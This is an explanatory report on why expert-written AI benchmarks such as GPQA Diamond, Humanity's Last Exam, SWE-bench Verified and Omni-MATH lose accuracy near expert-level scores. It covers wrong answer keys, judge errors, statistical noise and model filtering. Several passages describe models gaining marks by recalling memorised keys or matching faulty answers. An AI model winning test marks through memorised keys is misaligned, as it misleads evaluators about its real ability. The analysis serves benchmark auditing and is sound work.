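# Limits of expert-written benchmarks as AI performance approaches expert level

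## How expert-written tests work, and what a wrong answer does to the score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. Each question or task is called an item. In the simplest kind of benchmark, every item is a question, the makers hold an answer key (the answers they treat as correct), and the score is the percentage of items on which a system's response matches the key. For example, in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school arithmetic word problems, the system writes out a number and a program compares it with the number in the key. AI companies publish benchmark scores with most new models. OpenAI also uses these scores to help make decisions about safety and model releases, according to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

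Benchmark questions have become harder as AI systems have improved. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) traces the progression from primary-school arithmetic through high-school and college exams to graduate science. It also describes a regular life cycle in which scores on a new benchmark start below 50%, rise, and level off, often around 90 to 95%. Researchers then attribute the remaining errors to faults in the test and move on to something harder. At the most advanced levels, hardly anyone but a specialist can write the questions. The best-known expert-written tests are GPQA (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (many academic subjects) and FrontierMath (advanced mathematics). All of them depend on their writers' knowledge, which becomes a problem once the systems being tested perform at about the writers' level.

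### How the makers build one

Test makers usually start by recruiting specialists and collecting questions from them. Other specialists review each question, and often try to answer it without seeing the answer key. The makers drop questions that reviewers find unclear or too easy. Many also apply model filtering, keeping only the questions that current AI models get wrong. They then finalize the answer key, and a program grades answers against it. Some makers add an expert baseline, the score of human specialists who take the same test.

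Benchmarks vary in how closely they follow this pattern. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 43% included at least some new items that their makers had written by hand, and about 43% reused data from earlier benchmarks. Reuse can carry over wrong answers because a benchmark's answer key is fixed at release. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Daniel M., 2026) traced wrong answers that later benchmarks had copied unchanged from earlier ones. Of the 445 benchmarks, 81% were graded at least partly by exact matching against a key, and only 32% included a comparison with human performance.

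Every expert-written test needs people to do three things. Someone has to write a question hard enough that not all systems answer it correctly, someone has to know the answer, and someone, or a program acting for them, has to recognise a correct response, even in a form nobody expected.

A person can write a question and check answers to it without being able to solve it. For example, anyone with a computer can multiply two large prime numbers, ask for the factors of the product, and check a proposed pair by multiplying them, even without having kept the original primes. A program that checks a proposed solution this way, without being given the solution in advance, is called a verifier. Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, does this for mathematical proofs. But most questions in chemistry, law or history have no verifier, so their makers rely on an answer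 key, and errors in the key limit how accurate the test can be.

Answer keys contain mistakes. A key error is an item whose stated answer is wrong, or whose question is too flawed to have one right answer. Vendrow and colleagues found both kinds even in school arithmetic. One problem states that there are 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags there are, but the key gives the answer as 2. Another refers to ten cattle stalls at the start and twenty at the end. A third, from a high-school mathematics set, is about a curve but omits its equations.

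Expert review reduces such errors but does not eliminate them. In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 programming tasks, and published 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark uses hidden software tests in place of an answer key. Two years later the company carried out an audit, a systematic recheck of a benchmark after release, on 138 of the 500 tasks that one of its models often failed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws. Those tasks, about 82 in all, make up 16% of the whole benchmark, and the audit did not cover the other 362.

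### The arithmetic of a wrong key

A little algebra shows why audits of this kind find so much among the failures of strong models. Let *e* be the share of items with a wrong key, and let *a* be the model's true accuracy, the share of questions it really answers correctly. Suppose for now that a response never matches a wrong key. The model then earns marks only on the sound items, and only when it is right, so

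observed score = (1 − *e*) × *a*.

A system that is always right has *a* = 1 and scores 1 − *e*, which is the ceiling. If 5% of the keys are wrong, that system scores 95%.

The responses that the grader marks wrong come from two places. All the items with bad keys are among them, a share *e* of the test. So are the model's real mistakes on sound items, a share (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*). Among everything marked wrong, then, the share where the key is at fault is

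*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*)).

The table works this out for a test of 2,000 items with *e* = 5%, which means 100 bad keys and 1,900 sound ones.

| True accuracy | Observed score | Real mistakes | Bad keys | Share of "wrong" responses where the key is at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57.0% | 760 | 100 | 12% |
| 95% | 90.3% | 95 | 100 | 51% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 19 | 100 | 84% |

The number of bad keys stays at 100 as the model makes fewer real mistakes. These key errors take only three points off a weak model's score, but they account for most of the answers a strong model is marked down for. A researcher who reads through the strong model's failures to learn what it can't do will therefore mostly find mistakes in the key. Key errors outnumber the model's real mistakes once its own error rate falls below *e* / (1 − *e*), where *e* is the error rate of the key. For small *e*, this threshold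 is roughly *e* itself.

This is one route to saturation, which occurs when leading systems score so close to the ceiling that the test no longer separates them. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and their AI institutes, warns outside testers to check for saturation before they adopt a public benchmark. A few benchmark makers now estimate the ceiling themselves. For example, *TamilEOT* (2026), which describes a speech data set for detecting when a caller has finished speaking, estimates that its labels are 97.1% accurate and warns that a score much above that would mean agreeing with the labellers' mistakes. Its best model scores 86%, so label errors do not yet limit the scores.

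### When a wrong key gives marks away

A model's response can match a wrong key. Let *e* be the share of items with wrong keys, *a* the model's accuracy on the other items, and *m* the chance that its response to an item with a wrong key matches that key. The observed score is then (1 − *e*)*a* + *em*. The size of *m* depends on why the response matches.

Matching a wrong answer key by luck does little to distort scores. When the key to a four-option question is wrong, a model that knows the right answer loses the mark. A model that errs picks one of the three wrong options, and if it picks at random, it matches the key a third of the time. The chance of a lucky match is therefore *m* = (1 − *a*)/3, where *a* is the model's true accuracy. If 5% of keys are wrong (*e* = 5%), lucky matches add two-thirds of a percentage point to the score of a model with 60% true accuracy and less than a tenth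 of a point to the score of one with 95%.

In one test, the simple formula overstated the effect of badly worded questions. Vendrow and colleagues found 26 badly written problems and one with a wrong answer in a sample of 300 from GSM8K, so *e* is 9% (their introduction gives 5%, but the counts in their results come to 9%). The models they tested answered about 98% of the sound problems correctly. The formula therefore predicts a ceiling of 91%, with faulty problems accounting for 84% of the responses marked wrong. But the models averaged about 97% on the original sample, and faulty problems accounted for 48% of their errors. This means a typical model agreed with the key on about 22 of the 27 faulty problems.

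Part of the explanation must be that a clumsy question often has an obvious intended meaning, so the models interpret it as its authors did. Another part may be that the models were trained on these problems, since GSM8K has been public for years. We can't tell from the total scores how much each factor contributed. Either way, an auditor's count of "flawed" items is an upper limit on the marks a good system will lose to those flaws.

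SWE-Bench Pro, the programming benchmark that OpenAI recommended in place of SWE-bench Verified, is a clearer example of the same problem. OpenAI later audited it, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. The simple formula would cap scores at 70%, but the top score was already 80.3%. Some of the broken tasks have hidden tests so loose that an incomplete fix passes, which raises scores instead of lowering them. But the auditors found that fault in at most 9% of the tasks. Even if models passed all of those, the ceiling would rise only to 75% or 77%, depending on which of OpenAI's two counts is used. So either models also passed some tasks whose tests reject most valid solutions, or the auditors counted too many tasks as broken.

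A model can pass such a task from memory. If it saw the key during training and reproduces it, *m* approaches 1, and its score can reach 100% on a test where an honest expert would score 1 − *e*. In the audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks the auditors considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter name that the task description never mentioned, and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the name from the software's release notes.

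Memorisation also changes rankings, which key errors alone do not. When *m* is zero for every system, any system that correctly answers a question with a wrong key loses the mark, so the expected ranking stays the same. But if 5% of keys are wrong, a system with a true accuracy of 99% and no memory of the key scores 94.1%, while a system with a true accuracy of 96% and an *m* of 0.8 scores 95.2% and ranks higher despite being less accurate.

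Wrong keys can also help show whether a model has seen a benchmark. Land and Daniel M. examined reward models, which score other models' answers during training, on items whose keys they had identified as wrong. One leading reward model agreed with the wrong keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. They took this as a sign that the model had seen the benchmark or that its makers had tuned it too closely to it. Correcting the keys can also provide evidence that a model is not reciting them. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) corrected the public labels for the task of deciding which dictionary meaning a word has in a given sentence, then scored the models again. A model reciting the old labels should have lost marks on the 211 items whose labels had changed, but GPT-5.5 gained 190 marks and lost 5.

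### Errors in the grading

Grader errors occur when the grading program marks a correct response wrong because of its form, even though the answer key is right. The simplest of these errors involve formatting. The research group Epoch AI found that three older models scored between 13 and 15% on a four-option version of GPQA, where random guessing would average 25%. The models had not put their answers in the exact format the grading program looks for.

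Open-ended answers are much harder to grade, so many benchmarks now use another language model, known as a judge, to grade them. The judge extracts the final answer from the response and checks whether it means the same as the reference answer. Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level mathematics problems, came with its own judge, Omni-Judge. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) rechecked both the problems and the judge in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*.

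A mathematician with doctoral training read all the problems twice, edited 647 of them and set aside 247 as unsuitable for automatic grading. Some of the 247 referred to a missing picture. When GPT-5 replied to 28 such problems that it could not solve them without the figure, Omni-Judge marked 27 of the replies wrong. Others asked for an estimate and gave partial credit for close answers. One of GPT-5's estimates would have earned 18.44 points under the contest's own rule, but it received no credit because it was not the exact number.

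The team then gave the remaining 4,181 problems to five leading models and graded every response twice, once with Omni-Judge and once with GPT-5 mini, a general-purpose OpenAI model. The two judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, and two mathematicians examined 100 of these disagreements. After excluding cases where the problem or its reference answer was faulty, they found that Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the rest, mostly because it misjudged whether two expressions were equal. For example, it rejected (3 + √93)/6 where the reference answer was 1/2 + √93/6, which is the same number. Recognising a correct answer sometimes took expert work. For one problem, the reference answer was a long sum and GPT-5's answer was a short closed formula, and the mathematicians had to prove, with help from several AI models, that the two were equal.

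The two judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, but its overall score barely changed, from 83.5% under Omni-Judge to 84.5% under GPT-5 mini. One point is about 44 answers, so Omni-Judge must have rejected about 190 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted and accepted about 150 that GPT-5 mini rejected. Gemini 3 Pro's score changed more, from 83.4% under Omni-Judge to 89.9% under GPT-5 mini. Kimi K2 Thinking stayed at 87%, so the change of judge moved Gemini from third place to first. The judges' scores differed most on the hardest quarter of the problems, where Omni-Judge scored Gemini 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did and Kimi almost 4 points higher.

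Using a better judge does not correct errors in the reference answers. One Omni-MATH problem is to find all pairs of positive integers *m* and *n* for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The reference answer lists four pairs, none containing a number above 3. But 9 and 2 also work, since 17 divides 85, and GPT-5 correctly described an infinite family of solutions. GPT-5 mini, which was told to trust the reference answer, marked GPT-5's answer wrong. Omni-Judge marked it right, though for bad reasons. Ballon and colleagues found 11 wrong or incomplete reference answers among the 100 disagreements, but they did not systematically check the other reference answers, so *e* for Omni-MATH as a whole is unknown.

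Errors in the answer key and errors by the grader compound. If a share *e* of the keys are wrong and the grader rejects a share *g* of correct responses, the ceiling drops to (1 − *e*)(1 − *g*). With 5% bad keys and 3% wrongful rejections, that is about 92%. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science sensibly advises testers to check an automatic judge against human judgement on a representative sample. On a test like this one, that requires paying mathematicians to grade the sample.

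### How finely a score can separate two systems

Even with a perfect key and a perfect grader, chance enters through the choice of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items of a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of questions that the makers might have written. For a test of *n* independent questions, each marked right or wrong, a score *s* then has a standard error of

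√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*),

and the range from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it is the usual 95% confidence interval. On a test of 198 questions, the size of the much-used GPQA Diamond set, a score of 50% has a standard error of 3.6 points. A score of 95% has one of 1.5 points, so its interval runs from about 92 to 98.

NIST's *New Report*, from the US standards agency, separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider population of questions they represent. Claims about a model's ability in science are about the wider population. Running a model many times can measure its accuracy on the fixed questions as precisely as needed, but it helps less with the wider population because every run uses the same questions, 198 of them in GPQA Diamond. NIST observes that some pairs of models may differ significantly on those 198 questions but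 not on the wider population.

By convention, a gap between two models' scores is statistically significant when it exceeds 1.96 times its standard error. Miller calculates that a 198-question test, with one answer per question from each model, can reliably detect only gaps of 13.2 points or more. With ten answers per question, the minimum falls to 7.5 points. Both figures assume that the questions are spread evenly from easy to hard. When models score near the maximum, the standard error is smaller, but the gaps between their scores are smaller too.

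If two systems with true accuracies of 99% and 96% take a 198-question test with 5% of its answers keyed wrongly, their expected scores are 94.1% and 91.2%. The weaker system makes four times as many mistakes, which could matter a great deal to someone relying on it. But the expected gap is only 2.9 points, and it would have to exceed 5.1 to pass the usual threshold for statistical significance, since the standard error of the gap is 2.6 points if the two scores are treated as independent. Even a flawless system would be expected to beat the weaker one by only 3.8 points.

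Comparing the systems question by question is more efficient, because questions that both get right or both get wrong drop out, including those with wrong answer keys. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends this paired comparison as a general rule. It helps here, but not enough to show reliably which system is better. If the systems err independently, the better one should get about seven questions right that the other misses, and the worse one about two. Nine tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly 18% of the time.

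With so few informative questions, the standard formula becomes unreliable. At a score of 100% it gives a standard error of zero, even though a perfect score doesn't prove perfect ability. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual error bars tend to be far too small on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, and recommends other methods. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 16% of benchmarks came with any uncertainty estimate or statistical test for comparing results.

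Miller suggests that a new benchmark should have at least 1,000 questions. That is a demanding target because expert questions are expensive, and meeting it reduces only random error. At a score of 92% on 2,000 questions, the standard error is 0.6 points. But if no response matches a wrong answer key, the same score could mean a true accuracy of 94.8% if 3% of the keys are wrong, or 98.9% if 7% are. The real error rate could therefore be about 5% or about 1%, and adding more questions from the same writers, checked in the same way, would not show which.

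## GPQA: graduate science questions that AI now answers better than specialists

GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. David Rein and colleagues released it in 2023. "Google-proof" means a capable person from another field should usually fail to find the answer, even with unlimited web access. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. Most published scores come from GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that passed the strictest checks.

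The makers built GPQA for research on scalable oversight, according to LabIndex, a directory of AI benchmarks. Scalable oversight is the problem of how people can supervise an AI system that knows more than they do. Testing an oversight method requires a supervisor who can't judge the answers alone and a trusted answer key to check the supervisor's choices afterwards. For example, a physicist might listen to two models argue for different answers to a chemistry question and then choose one. If this brings the physicist's accuracy closer to a chemist's, the method has helped. The makers' summary, quoted by the blogger Belshaw, shows that they expected the questions to stay hard enough for such experiments on models far better than those of 2023. AI developers mostly used GPQA to test the models themselves.

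### How specialists wrote and checked the questions

In NYU's *Can Good Benchmarks Contain Mistakes?*, one of GPQA's makers described how the questions were written and tested. A specialist wrote each question, a second specialist in the same field tried to answer it, and the writer could then revise it once. Another specialist tried to answer the resulting version. Three skilled people from outside the field also attempted each question with web access, and large bonuses for correct answers encouraged them to spend more than 35 minutes on it on average. The work cost about $120,000, not counting the maker's salary. Pay averaged almost $100 an hour, and each question took roughly two hours of paid time.

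Specialists, who held or were pursuing PhDs, agreed with the answer key 65% of the time, and outsiders agreed 34% of the time. The makers read every specialist's response and found that in a quarter of the disagreements with the key, the specialist explicitly described making a mistake. Counting those cases as agreement raises the specialists' figure to 74%. The remaining 26% includes both flawed questions and mistakes that specialists didn't notice, so the NYU post treats it as an upper limit on the share of flawed questions.

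All of this applies to the complete collection, before the makers filtered it. People often quote the 65% figure without that detail. For example, Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a results page from a company that tests AI models, wrongly gives it as the specialists' score on the 198 Diamond questions.

### Two human scores for Diamond

A question could enter Diamond if both specialists answered it correctly, or if one did and the other made a demonstrable mistake. At least two of the three outsiders also had to have answered it incorrectly, according to *GPQA Diamond* by Vals AI, another testing company.

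Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) puts the specialists' accuracy on Diamond at 81.3%, although its chart shows 81.2%. With two specialists per question, 81.3% means that one of them was wrong on about 74 of the 198 questions, which fits the rule above. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a simpler rule in which both specialists had to be right, but then their score would have been 100%.

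The makers chose these questions partly by looking at the same specialists' answers, which inflates the specialists' score because a question that one of them happened to know or guessed was more likely to be included. In 2024, OpenAI recruited new specialists, who didn't have that advantage. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that its o1 model, which reasons at length before answering, beat these experts with PhDs on the Diamond questions. The experts scored just under 70%, according to an article quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. Testing documentation from UK Government BEIS gives a more exact figure of 69.7% but credits it to the GPQA paper. That credit is almost certainly a mistake, since the paper's own specialists scored 81.3% on Diamond and 69.7% matches OpenAI's group.

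The 69.7% score is the better estimate of how a new specialist would do, though the two groups may also have differed in ability, time or effort. Neither score measures the best people can do, because each specialist worked alone, for around 15 minutes in the original project, and according to the NYU post, two experts in the same subfield can know quite different things.

The choice of baseline changes when AI overtook specialists by only three months. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1 scored 77.3%, beating OpenAI's group of specialists but not the original group. In December, o3 beat both with 87.7%. o1's scores varied by subject, with 92.8% in physics, 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. OpenAI cautioned that o1 was better than a PhD only at "some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve".

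### Scores from 2023 to 2026

When GPQA came out, GPT-4 scored 39% on the full set and almost the same on Diamond. The table shows how scores on Diamond have risen since.

| Model | Date | Diamond score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 38.8% | Stanford HAI |
| o1 | September 2024 | 77.3% | OpenAI |
| o3 | December 2024 | 87.7% | Stanford HAI |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 91.7% | Vals AI |
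| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 95.5% | Vals AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | autumn 2026 | 96.3% | Artificial Analysis |

Another tracker, LLM Reference's *GPQA*, lists a best score of 96.4%, which Google's Gemini 4 Argon achieved in an October 2026 run by Epoch AI. Scores rose by about 49 points between GPT-4 and o3, but by less than 9 in the nearly two years after o3.

Developers don't seem to have exaggerated their results. Epoch AI compared the claimed scores of eight leading models with its own runs and found no significant differences, though its standard errors of 2 to 3 points could hide slight exaggeration. How the test is run affects scores far more. In *The Metanym Game* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro got only 82 of the 198 questions right (41%) because a length limit left 103 responses without a readable answer. When the testers raised the limit and asked those questions again, only 13 responses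 remained unusable. UK Government BEIS measured GPT-5.1 at 65.2%, while Vals AI measured it at 86.6%. The UK run took two minutes, compared with 70 for Gemini 3 Pro, so GPT-5.1 probably did little reasoning.

By September 2026, Vals AI had archived Diamond and stopped running it on new models. Artificial Analysis (2026) had also removed it from its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score, and called it "an exceptional scientific reasoning evaluation that has now been saturated".

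On the final Vals AI leaderboard, the top 17 models, from eight developers, all scored between 92.4% and 95.5%, a range of six questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February, finished four questions ahead of Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.1. On the revised Intelligence Index, Fable 5.1 came first and Google ranked seventh among developers. The two rankings measure different things and needn't agree, but a four-question lead on Diamond is weak evidence that one model is better at science.

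### The last seven questions

The Diamond set has 198 questions, so each is worth about half a percentage point. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%, which means it disagrees with the answer key on about seven questions. Its lead over Gemini 3.8 Flash, a much cheaper model that scored 95.3%, is two questions. The standard error at this level is 1.3 points, so Astra's 95% confidence interval runs from about 94% to 99%.

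Some of those seven questions probably have faulty answer keys. LabIndex reports that Epoch AI examined the questions that models kept missing and estimated that about 8% of Diamond's 198 questions, or about 16, might be invalid, while at least 90% were valid. A model marked wrong on every invalid question could score at most 92%. LabIndex puts the ceiling at about 95%, assuming that 5 to 10% of the questions are invalid. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon have scored above both figures.

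These scores are consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that at least 90% of the questions are valid, because a test with 97% valid questions would also satisfy it. The scores do rule out the idea that a good model must miss every invalid question. If 16 questions are invalid and Astra disagrees with the key on only seven, it must have matched the key on at least nine of the 16. Three explanations are plausible, and all of them can be partly true.

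Many invalid questions have two defensible answers, one of which is in the key. A model that knows the subject would pick the keyed answer about half the time. With 16 such questions it would gain eight marks, and if it made no mistakes elsewhere it would score 96.0%, almost exactly what the best models get. *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), which covers a benchmark on UK public health guidance, uses the same reasoning. Based on a review of 800 questions, it estimates that 5.5% were invalid or ambiguous. But it estimates a ceiling of about 97%, because in most of these questions a second option was as good as the keyed one.

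This explanation works only if the model answers nearly every valid question correctly. If Astra made three mistakes on valid questions, it could miss only four of the 16 invalid ones, and a model choosing between two options at random would miss four or fewer about 4% of the time.

A model can also beat chance on a flawed question by working out what its writer meant, as models did with badly worded school arithmetic. The NYU post describes a quantum computing question with incorrect wording and a wrong coefficient. One of the original specialists admitted making a careless mistake on it, accepted the writer's answer, and noted that a solver could have found it by checking which options met certain mathematical conditions. A physicist who wrote to the benchmark's makers after the release could tell which answer they intended despite the error. The post therefore argues that progress above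 the ceiling increasingly measures how well a model predicts question writers' mistakes.

Diamond's selection rule should have removed most of the flawed questions. Its creator estimated that between 74% and 100% of the remaining questions are sound, and guessed that the true figure is near the top of that range. A rough calculation shows that the share of flawed questions left in the set depends heavily on how often specialists agree with a wrong answer key.

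Suppose 26% of the complete collection was flawed, and specialists matched the key on a quarter of the flawed questions by guessing. To score 65% overall, they must have answered 79% of the sound questions correctly. Two independent specialists would then both match the key on 62% of the sound questions and 6% of the flawed ones, so about 3% of the questions that passed would be flawed. If specialists instead matched the key on half the flawed questions, because many had two defensible answers, the share would be 15%. Epoch AI's figure of 8% is between these. The calculation can't determine the true share because it ignores the outsiders' results and the questions that were included despite one specialist's mistake.

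Land and Daniel M. used statistics to flag 6 of the 165 Diamond questions in their data as suspicious. Weaker models answer these questions almost at random, while stronger models converge on an answer that differs from the key. At that rate, the full set of 198 would contain about seven such questions, which is also the number Astra misses, though this may be a coincidence. The pattern doesn't prove that the keys are wrong, because the question writers designed some options to look right to people who know a little. One flagged question asks which problems in genomics are the "most common sources" of errors that are hard to spot, which looks like a matter of judgement.

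Much higher estimates are hard to reconcile with the scores. *Humanity's Last Hallucination* (2026), an audit by an independent researcher who relied heavily on AI models as checkers, claims that at least 26% of Diamond is defective. That would be about 51 questions, and Astra's answers would have to match the key on at least 44 of them. Some of the defects may be real, but the best models can be losing marks on very few of them.

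GPQA has been public since 2023, so its questions and answers can end up in training data, where models can memorise them. Some developers try to prevent this. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3 evaluation datasets*, for example, lists GPQA Diamond among the tests whose questions should be filtered out of the data used in later stages of training. Such filtering can miss reworded copies.

Earlier models don't appear to have been repeating a memorised answer key. Daily News' *Audit of Major LLM Benchmarks Reveals 12% of Questions Were Broken* describes an audit of GPQA and two other benchmarks, made when the best models seemed stuck at 92 to 93% on Diamond. Top models scored about 98% on cleaned versions of the tests. A model that had memorised the faulty keys would have gained little from the cleaning.

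But the same audit makes the later scores more suspicious. A model that scores 92.5% misses about 15 questions. If the 98% figure holds for Diamond, only about four of those were real mistakes, and the other 11 were on faulty questions. Astra misses only seven, so it would have to match the answer key on at least four faulty questions that earlier models got "wrong". It may have memorised those answers, become better at guessing what the writers meant, or been lucky.

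Lucky matches and somewhat fewer than 16 invalid questions are enough to explain a score of 96%. Memorisation may have added a few marks, but a model that had memorised every key would score 100%, and none has done so. Testers could look for memorisation by correcting the faulty keys and scoring the models again, as the study of word meanings did, but they would first have to know which keys are faulty. GPQA's maker could think of only one way to measure how often specialists had agreed with a writer for the wrong reasons, which was to have the writers and specialists go through every question together.

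## Humanity's Last Exam: how selecting for difficulty also selected for errors

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 questions in more than a hundred academic subjects. The research organisation Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released it in January 2025, a few months after o1 overtook specialists on GPQA. They wanted a test that the newest models would fail, so they rejected questions those models could answer.

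About 41% of the questions are in mathematics, and the rest range from chemistry to classics. One asks how many pairs of tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Another gives a Roman tombstone inscription in Palmyrene script and asks for a translation. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, with at least five options, and the others require a short, exact answer. A language model compares each response with the answer key.

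### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

Nearly 1,000 people from 50 countries contributed questions to the exam, as the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in their *Nature* paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Most were professors, researchers or graduate degree holders. The exam's makers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, a total of $500,000. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

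Contributors had to test each question on the leading models of late 2024 before submitting it. These were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview if the question had no image. A question with an exact answer could go forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could go forward if no more than one model got it right, since a model might guess correctly. The makers logged more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that met these criteria.

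Reviewers with graduate degrees then read the 13,000 questions. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews, mainly to help its contributor make it more precise. Organisers and reviewers picked the final questions from about 6,000 candidates. They published 2,500 and kept others private to check later whether models had memorised the public ones.

According to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the preprint released with the questions, a review was meant to take three to five minutes, and reviewers did not have to verify the full accuracy of the contributor's solution if that would take more than five. Full verification would usually take longer than that for a question that requires graduate training and that several AI models have just answered incorrectly.

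GPQA paid a second specialist to answer each question without seeing the answer key, whereas the contributor of an HLE question could be the only person who had ever worked out its answer.

The benchmark's makers later invited the public to report faulty questions and checked each report by hand, sometimes with the contributor's help. They also looked for questions that a model got right with web search but wrong without it, and removed those whose answers were easy to find online. Scale Labs says some of the removed questions were replaced with others from a backup pool.

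### Why the filter keeps wrong keys

When every model fails a question, either the question is too hard for them or the contributor has written down the wrong answer. Model filtering doesn't distinguish these cases. If a model correctly answers a question whose key is wrong, its answer won't match the key, so the question counts as hard and passes the filter.

The makers' own counts show how strong this effect could be. Suppose, as an illustration, that 5% of the 70,000 attempted questions, or 3,500, had a wrong answer key. If no model ever matched a wrong key, all 3,500 would pass the filter. About 13,000 questions passed in total, so only about 9,500 of the 66,500 sound questions could have passed. Questions with wrong keys would then make up 27% of those that passed, more than five times their original share, before any human reviewer had seen them.

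The same calculation that gave the share of a model's "wrong" responses caused by errors in the answer key applies here, because model filtering discards the questions where the models' answers match the key and builds the test from the rest.

Better models therefore make the problem worse. In the illustration, at least one model correctly answered about 86% of the sound questions. If that share had been 95%, questions with wrong keys would have made up 51% of those that passed, and at 99% they would have made up 84%. A test maker who used the same method today, with much stronger models and equally careful contributors, would collect mostly questions with wrong keys.

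The real share before review could have been lower than 27%, because the filter rejects a wrongly keyed question when a model makes the same mistake as the contributor. This is most likely when the question is multiple-choice or the mistake comes from a popular source. If the filter rejected a quarter of the wrongly keyed questions this way, the share would be 20%.

Retries have the opposite effect. Some of the 70,000 attempts were revised versions of earlier questions, because a contributor could change a question that a model had answered correctly and try again. The makers encouraged contributors to change details, such as the number of answer options, when a model had reached the right answer through bad reasoning. Each change could introduce an error, and contributors had good reason to stop as soon as the models failed.

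The models' responses could have helped find errors in HLE. When strong models agreed on an answer that differed from GPQA's key, Land and Daniel M. took it as a sign that the key might be wrong. In HLE, questions with the same pattern passed the filter, and some contributors won prize money for them.

Human review then had to reduce the share of errors. The makers finally estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers, or about 385 of 2,500. To get from 27% to 15.4%, reviewers and later corrections would have had to keep sound questions at twice the rate of questions with wrong answers. That seems achievable even in five minutes, since some errors are obvious to a specialist.

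### Biology and chemistry answers that the literature contradicts

The 15.4% estimate comes from the second of two rounds of audits before release. In these audits, the makers recruited students from leading US universities to solve a sample of questions in full. The students, contributors and organisers then discussed any suspected errors until they agreed. The first round revealed common types of flawed question, such as those that depended on rounded numbers, and the makers removed or revised similar ones throughout the collection. The second round used new questions. The *Nature* paper gives the sample size as 200 per round, while Phan and colleagues give 300. With 200, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 20%.

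FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, found a higher rate in July 2025. It began its audit after testing its agents on HLE's biology and chemistry questions and noticing odd answers. Human experts and FutureHouse's research tools compared the answers and the contributors' reasoning with published work. For 29 ± 3.7% of the text-only questions in these subjects, they found peer-reviewed evidence that directly conflicted with the answer. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025), a forum post, quotes the audit at length.

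The margin of error looks too narrow. A standard 95% interval of that width would need about 580 questions, and HLE has only about 450 in biology, medicine and chemistry, including those with images. FutureHouse may have narrowed the margin because it checked a large part of a small set. Even with a margin twice as wide, the rate would be above 20%.

One of the disputed questions asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The answer key gives oganesson, an artificial element of which scientists have made only five atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid, that some chemists think it is too reactive to count as noble, and that papers on the noble gases in terrestrial matter leave it out. A model could still be marked correct by guessing what kind of trick the contributor intended.

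Another question asks how long a single-dose ampule of medicine remains usable after opening in a sterile environment. The answer key gives one hour. But FutureHouse and an independent expert read the US standard as applying that limit to vials and requiring pharmacists to use an ampule immediately. They traced the likely mistake to a slide in a presentation on a Californian pharmacy board's website, and noted that AI research tools often repeat it. A model with web access can therefore match this wrong key without having seen HLE.

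The case against a third answer is weaker. According to the answer key, adult snakeflies, a type of predatory insect, have been seen feeding on nectar. FutureHouse searched for a record of this and found none, but conceded that one might exist somewhere hard to search. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reported the audit's figure as a rate of incorrect or misleading answers. As the snakefly example shows, that goes a little too far, because papers that conflict with an answer are strong evidence against it but don't always prove it wrong.

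FutureHouse blamed the errors on the incentive to write questions that AI models couldn't answer. It argued that this had encouraged "gotcha" questions so convoluted that they confused the people who wrote and reviewed them.

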